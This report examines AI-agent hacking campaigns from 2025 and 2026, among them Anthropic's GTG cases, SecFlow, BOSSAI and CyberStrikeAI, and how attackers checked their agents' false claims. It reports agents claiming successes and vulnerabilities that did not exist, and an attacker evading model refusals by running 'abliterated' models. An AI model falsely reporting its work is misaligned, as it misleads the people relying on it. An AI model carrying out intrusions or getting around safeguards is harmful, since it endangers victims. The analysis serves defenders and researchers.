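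Anthropic's account has a little outside support. One expert told Live Science that the need to correct false findings and the small number of successful intrusions "ring true", even if Anthropic overstated the autonomy. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for a different group and concluded that the group was using language models, partly because it made nonsensical decisions. Volexity could see the attackers' mistakes but not the model, while Anthropic had a record of what Claude wrote and only partial knowledge of what happened on the victims' networks.

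### Whether the attacks succeeded

That partial view also makes the intrusions harder to count. Claude's own reports could not establish the number, since it sometimes claimed successes that had not happened. Anthropic says its investigation validated a handful of intrusions but does not describe how. It also says its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, so they would have needed some of the same checks as the attackers. The true number may be higher, because the group could have continued without Claude on networks it had already entered.

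SC Media interprets "a handful" as a success rate of roughly 10% to 17%, or three to five of the 30 targets. Ars Technica questions the value of the automation at such a low rate, and asks whether more traditional methods would have produced more successes. Nobody can answer the second question, because no comparable group attacked the same targets by hand. Large technology companies and government agencies tend to be well defended, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts during the campaign, which may have cut short some attacks that would have worked. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent could hack, and an even poorer measure of how often its claims were true.

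Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the group may have wanted to be noticed. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely monitored model when they could run one of their own. If the group wanted to send the US government a message, a few intrusions would have been enough. This is speculation, and convenience or Claude's skill at programming could explain the choice just as well.

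At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data and picked out proprietary information, so its errors did not stop every attack. Whether they stopped others is unclear, because Anthropic does not say how any particular attempt failed. A false password may have wasted hours on one target, while another may have had no flaw that Claude could use. IAPS adds that the operation's actual impact is unknown. Other attackers apparently still considered the method worth using, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

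## How attackers in 2026 handled false claims

Many of the attackers who adopted this method in 2026 also built checks into it. Anthropic's September report describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In four of them, the attackers tested or vetted at least some of what their agents found. Anthropic labels such attackers GTG, for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number.

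### Four checking routines

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who stole data from hotel-booking and financial platforms before turning to AI companies. For each target, the operator kept a file listing what to attack, and a scaffold divided the work among parallel agents. The workflow re-tested the agents' findings to check that they gave working access, added those that passed to a report and moved on to the next target. If the re-test worked properly, a password that the server refused would not have reached the report. Anthropic does not say whether a fixed program or another model judged the result.

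The same operator also ran an open-source penetration-testing platform whose agents attacked websites without supervision. The agents tried to exploit flaws as they found them, which served as a partial check, and stored potential findings and credentials in the operator's workspace. Anthropic doesn't mention any re-testing on this platform, so a person or another program presumably still had to separate the real findings from the false ones.

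GTG-50014 is a loose set of criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Most of their break-ins began with a stolen password or key, and a claim that one works is among the easiest to check. One member's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an ordinary secret-scanning program to search them for keys that developers had left in the code. The system forwarded verified results to a message channel as they came in. According to Anthropic, the group tested everything it found before using or selling it, partly by trying it on the real service.

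A login test rejects invented passwords as well as outdated ones, so this routine protects attackers from both. It does not show that the criminals distrusted their agents, since stolen passwords go out of date no matter who collects them, and thieves tested them long before language models existed.

GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that includes at least two undergraduates, used agents to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The operators told the agents to require evidence for each flaw. The agents then wrote attack code, ran it against copies of the product in a lab and revised it until it worked. In one workflow, they found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

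An attack that works in the lab proves that the flaw exists in that copy of the product, but the intended victim may run a different version or have switched off the vulnerable part. Anthropic says the group also tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations, but gives no results for those attempts.

GTG-50029 is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Some of the attacker's sub-agents vetted findings from different AI models, but Anthropic does not describe how. If they only read each other's reports, the check was weaker than a login test, because several models can accept the same plausible mistake. The attacker also built a lab to develop one attack and wrote a program that tested stolen keys for AI services before using them.

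| Attacker | Check | Evidence it could produce | Results that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50020 | Re-tests findings for access | Working access to the target | 26 GB of data from one victim, and an AI vendor's keys |
| GTG-50014 | Tries stolen keys and logins | A service that accepts them | Data on about 200 organisations through one supplier, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Demands evidence, then tests attacks in a lab | An attack that works on a copy | Access to systems or data at three of about 50 targets |
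| GTG-50029 | Has sub-agents vet findings from several models | Another model's agreement, or more if it ran tests | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Readers cannot use the last column to rank the checks. GTG-50029 may have had the weakest check of the four and still got into a third of its targets, but many of those targets were websites of political groups, which are probably easier to enter than government networks. GTG-50020 found one route into an AI vendor and repeated it against about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get that access failed.

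### What people still did

People in these operations chose the targets, decided how to make money from the results and reviewed what the agents brought back. Anthropic places GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 at the autonomous end of its range, with agents that worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. GTG-10007's operators mostly developed the system and read its output, but joined the attack directly once the system had found a way in. They did so only against victims in China, although their agents also looked for openings abroad.

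"Review of results" could mean that an operator checked whether a claimed break-in happened, or that the operator accepted the claim and decided which of the stolen files to sell. Anthropic does not distinguish between the two, so its account doesn't make clear how much human effort went into catching false claims.

Some operators were poorly placed to catch an agent's false claims. Anthropic uses the term "vibe hacking" for a style in which the operator sets a general goal, such as stealing a company's data, and lets the agent explore the network, write programs and summarise what it has done. The operator may not understand the victim's systems. An operator like this can see whether a customer database has arrived, but probably can't tell whether the agent is right that a certain account controls the company's backups.

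The speed of these attacks also left little time for careful review. A GTG-50014 attacker went from one stolen developer key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At half an hour per claim, a reviewer could have checked six claims in that time. Either the attack depended on very few uncertain claims, or the attacker tested them by trying the next step of the attack.

Human direction did not make the attacks less harmful. Anthropic notes that in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step.

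### No mention of hallucination

In its 2025 report, Anthropic called hallucination an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The cyber section of the September 2026 report does not mention hallucination or give an error rate for any case. Newer models may well make fewer false claims, but there are other explanations for the omission.

The 2025 report covered a single campaign and had space to describe that campaign's failures. The later report covers seven kinds of misuse, from fraud to weapons, and its cyber section is mostly about speed, scale and the skill that attackers no longer need. Anthropic also says it picked the most notable and novel cases, which are unlikely to include an agent that wasted time on credentials it had made up.

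The checks may have hidden the errors. If GTG-50020's re-test discarded half of what the agents reported, the operator and anyone who later studied the report would have seen a fairly clean one. The re-test suggests that the operator expected some findings to fail, but it does not show how many did, or whether they failed because the agents had invented them.

### A false claim that outlasted 27 failed tests

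An investigation published the same month shows how a checking rule can fail. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign across six countries. Hunt.io found five of the operator's working directories open on the internet, along with the files for SecFlow, a scaffold that divided each attack among specialised agents. These agents could run on Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek.

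Before accepting a finding, SecFlow's written instructions required an agent to make control requests (ordinary requests for comparison), reproduce the result, collect evidence of its impact and check its severity. A control request could have exposed ARTEMIS's false login.

An agent reported without evidence that it had exploited a flaw in Shiro, a program that handles logins for web applications. The claim carried over into later tasks, and SecFlow kept giving its agents work that made sense only if the claim was true, even as more than 27 follow-up tests failed. Hunt.io's list of key findings does not name the model that made the claim.

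Failed tests should have counted against it. If a test always fails when the claim is false and has a chance *q* of failing even when the claim is true, then:

odds that the claim is true after *n* failures = odds before × *q*^*n*

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a flaw is real, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that a test of a real flaw fails half the time. After five failures, the odds are 9 to 32, or about a 22% chance that the flaw is real. After ten, the chance is below 1%. This assumes that the tests fail independently. If one firewall had blocked them all, 27 failures would be little better evidence than one. Even then, an agent should have looked for the common cause before building on the claim.

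SecFlow apparently had no rule that lowered its confidence in a finding once it was accepted. Its agents shared files, so later agents could use earlier discoveries, and false discoveries could last as long as real ones. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, agents tended to ignore evidence against an early error. The same thing happened with SecFlow in a real attack, despite instructions written to prevent it.

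The case also raises doubts about GTG-10007's instruction to require evidence, because a model can fail to follow an instruction without detecting the failure. GTG-10007 backed up the instruction with a lab test, whereas SecFlow's rules seem to have depended on the agents' own judgement, at least for this claim.

Hunt.io confirmed that, despite the false claim about Shiro, the attackers broke into a district government in Beijing, an education company's AI platform and a university's campus-card system. At the district government, they took 822 account records and some health documents. When they copied one large file in 37 parts, they checked the size of each part before joining them. Software can fully check whether a part is the right size, but checking the claim about Shiro required someone to interpret a server's replies.

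### BOSSAI and its operator

The most detailed public account of false claims in a 2026 attack is *BOSSAI*, published in November by the security company Acronis. BOSSAI was a set of 12 agents, nine of them in use, that one man in Taiwan ran against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the agents got into systems or collected data at about ten of these organisations, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand.

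In one of the false findings, a scanning tool reported that the web server of Taiwan's national disaster-response centre had a critical flaw that would have let an outsider run commands on it. Blueinfy warned that agents can inherit the errors of the scanners they run, so this may not strictly have been a hallucination.

According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, some agents also invented vulnerabilities, and some mistook failed tests for successful discoveries. More than half of the high and critical findings from one of the operator's penetration-testing tools were false. At 30 minutes per finding, a reviewer would have spent over an hour for each real one. Lagonsin does not give the number of findings, so the total review time is unknown.

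Commercial models helped the attacker build his infrastructure but refused to find or exploit flaws, and several asked for proof that he had permission. According to Acronis, Chinese open models also refused and lectured him on the law. So he turned to "abliterated" models, whose safety training has been removed, and ran them on his own hardware. These models carried out nearly all of the attacks, and Lagonsin blames them for false findings and missed targets.

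Removing a model's refusals may also make it a worse hacker. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports 82 simulated attacks on a cloud network. The original model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained administrator rights in 20.5% of runs, and versions without refusals did so in 2.3%. Those percentages fit eight successes in 39 runs and one in 43. Tracebit sells decoys that detect intruders. Its test measured success rather than truthfulness, so it explains only part of BOSSAI's trouble. Small models on limited hardware would probably have struggled even with their refusals intact.

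BOSSAI is therefore a poor guide to how often the leading models make false claims. It suggests that refusals can raise an attacker's error rate by pushing him towards weaker models. But refusals don't stop every attacker. Anthropic's report describes several who got Claude to attack real networks, in some cases with keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

### A person in the middle who was not a check

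BOSSAI's agents could not talk to each other. The operator read, or at least handled, their output and pasted one agent's report into another to continue an attack. In principle this was close human supervision, because claims could pass between agents only through him.

In practice, the operator had more output than he could handle and had told the agents not to bother him. A person who pastes a report without testing it passes on its errors, and the next agent may give the claim more weight because its operator supplied it. A person can therefore take part in every handover without reviewing anything, so the approvals in the 2025 campaign may not mean that anyone checked the agents' claims either.

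The attacker also missed targets by leaving the agents unsupervised. During a search related to Mexico, one agent found a Honduran military system and dropped it as outside its instructions. Acronis considers this a mistake from the attacker's point of view, since a person might have pursued the system. The operator would probably have reversed the decision, but a validator that checks claims would not have caught it because the agent had claimed nothing false.

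Most of the attacks that worked were simple, and their success was easy to recognise. The agents used a default password to enter a database at a company that supplies fire-dispatch technology, and could reach at least 18 tables. They found a Taipei platform that displayed patient records without a login. At a lending firm and three Thai universities, they extracted data through SQL injection. In each case, the attacker could look at real records, which an imaginary flaw would not produce, so he could keep whatever data came back without working out which of his agents' reports were false.

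BOSSAI's success rate depends on which targets are counted. It succeeded against ten of hundreds of targets, or a few percent at most. But Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, notes that the agents had attacked only about 15 other organisations without a confirmed break-in. Many of the rest had only been listed or scanned. If only real attempts are counted, the rate is ten in about 25, or 40%, which would be alarming for one person with unreliable models. Neither figure measures how accurate the agents' reports were.

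### Other campaigns

Several other reports from 2026 mention checks but give little information about how well they worked. In October, researchers at the security firm TrendAI found a server from which attackers had used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool, mostly against targets in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a fixed workflow in which 44 agents looked for flaws, validated them, exploited them and wrote reports. The platform had taken at least 19 organisations through validation and produced a report and an index of evidence for each.

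Those 19 reports do not amount to 19 break-ins, and an evidence index is reliable only if the items in it are. These neat reports deserve some suspicion if the CyberStrike scaffold that invented flags in Peng and colleagues' study was an earlier version of the same tool. TrendAI does not know which models the attackers used.

Attackers now often rely on public tools. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 open-source hacking scaffolds and identifies 14 that have been used in real attacks. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used public frameworks. ARTEX, which treated planted secrets as real in Roh and colleagues' experiment, has also appeared in attacks on South Korea and Japan. The faults that researchers find in these tools, such as a stopping rule that accepts a placeholder as a flag, are therefore likely to affect criminals too, unless the criminals fix them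 first.

Google's threat researchers described a faster campaign in September. A criminal group used a team of agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the agents collected more than five a minute, too many for one person to test by hand. The total also doesn't show how many of the credentials worked.

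Some attackers also use AI to do the checking. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report* reports Google's finding that APT45, a North Korean group, used AI to validate thousands of pieces of attack code. "Validate" could mean running the code on a test system or only asking a model whether it looks right.

In July, agents attacked Taiwan's government. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. As many as eight agents worked at once. OODA Loop's *China Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* says that they assessed possible flaws, then evaluated and improved their successive attacks. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion, which is better evidence of success than an agent's log because the victim can see which accounts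 the intruder used.

### Counting attacks that AI ran

Miessler, a security writer, also maintains *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of reported attacks in which somebody used AI or probably did. By 17 November 2026 it contained 289, sorted by how much of the attack the AI ran:

| Role of the AI | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the attack on its own | 25 | 9% |
| Ran it semi-autonomously | 67 | 23% |
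| Assisted a person | 197 | 68% |

The first two groups together grew from none of the 27 incidents in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 (16%) and 79 of 177 in 2026 (45%). Attackers evidently did not wait for agents to stop making false claims before using them.

The 9% doesn't measure how many hacking agents can work alone, because the list includes phone scams with cloned voices and video calls with fake executives, in which no agent attacked a computer. Leaving those out would raise the share. But the share may also be inflated, because the labels depend on how a publisher described the attack, and publishers often favor the word "autonomous". SecureWorld covered the Taiwan case under the headline *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, while other accounts called it "near-autonomous" and Taiwanese officials described it as a mixture of conventional hacking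 and AI agents.

The site grades the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI, and rates 146 incidents as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. A confirmed grade means that a well-placed source, such as the model's provider or the victim, has evidence that the attacker used AI. It does not mean that the agent's claims were true or that the attack succeeded. Only 57 incidents have two or more independent publishers, so most have no second account that could correct the first.

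Miessler warns that some entries are probably wrong and others missing. According to the site, it counts what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened". Greater interest in such attacks could account for part of the growth since 2024, but a rise from nothing to 45% is hard to explain by that alone.

### What each investigator can see

Nobody who reports on these campaigns sees a whole one:

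| Investigator | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Company that provides the model | The attacker's requests and the model's replies | Work done with other models, and most of what happens on the victim's network |
| Researchers who find the attacker's server | Saved conversations, commands, tools and stolen data | Anything the attacker deleted or kept elsewhere |
| Firm that investigates a break-in | Traces on the victim's network | The agent's reports to its operator |
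| Compiler of a public list | Published accounts | Attacks that nobody published |

Finding a false claim takes evidence of both what the agent reported and what was true of the target. A model provider may read that Claude logged in to a server without knowing whether it did, while the victim's investigators may find 40 failed logins without knowing that the agent reported one as a success. Some organisations can combine both kinds of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigated, but these will often be different attacks.

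Attackers' habits further limit what the provider can see. GTG-50029 compared findings from several models, so it might have checked a claim in a system that Anthropic does not run. The attacker also rotated requests among stolen keys so that they mixed with the rightful owners' traffic. Anthropic says it loses sight of influence campaigns once they go live and must then rely on other people's data. It makes no such general statement about hacking, where the model may still be in use during the break-in, but it likewise cannot see what the attacker does afterwards without Claude.

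A recovered server usually provides the best evidence of false claims. Acronis had more than 90,000 files from BOSSAI, including the agents' conversations and the operator's commands, and Reyes reports that Acronis researchers watched the operation for 12 days. The security company Dream recovered about 1,400 files from the Taiwan government attack. Researchers can use such records to compare an agent's claims with its tool output, as Peng and colleagues did in their controlled study.

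But these researchers face the same problem as the attacker, because the server is full of the agents' own reports and some of them are false. A report of a successful login does not prove that the login worked. Acronis seems to have been careful about this, and lists several targets as having no confirmed compromise. People can overstate findings too, though, and The Hacker News found a discrepancy in Acronis's account of the Taipei patient platform. The summary says that breaches at emergency services and universities led to the theft of medical and personal data, while the detailed section says only that the platform exposed its records.

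Recovered servers are also an unusual sample. Hunt.io, TrendAI and Acronis could all study these operations because the attackers had left their servers open. An operator who makes that mistake may be equally careless about checking an agent's claims. More disciplined groups probably check more and are less likely to have their failures exposed.

### Why failed attacks go unreported

Failures rarely appear in any kind of report. A company that blocks an agent's invented password may record it as one failed login among thousands. If nothing was stolen, the company often has no reason to investigate and no duty to tell anyone. The attacker will not publish the failure, and a security firm looking for readers will prefer to write about a successful attack, such as a theft of ambulance records. Acronis calls the failure rate of AI agents "severely underreported and misunderstood".

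A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose 1,000 groups attack with agents. A hundred of them check their agents' claims well and succeed half the time, while the other 900 check badly and succeed 5% of the time. Investigators publish half of the successes and 2% of the failures:

| | Groups | Successes | Published successes | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
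| Good checks | 100 | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| Poor checks | 900 | 45 | 22.5 | 17.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 47.5 | 18.1 |

Only 9.5% of the attacks succeed, but 72% of the published ones do. Groups with good checks make up a tenth of all attackers but 40% of those in the reports. Someone who read every report would wrongly conclude that agents usually succeed and that careful checking is common.

The real proportions are unknown. Reports may also miss the most capable operations, because an attacker with excellent checks may make so few failed attempts that nobody notices the break-in. Reports can show that something is possible, such as theft from dozens of organisations within two days by agents that did nearly all of the work, but they cannot provide a rate of false claims because no one has counted the attacks that failed because of such claims.
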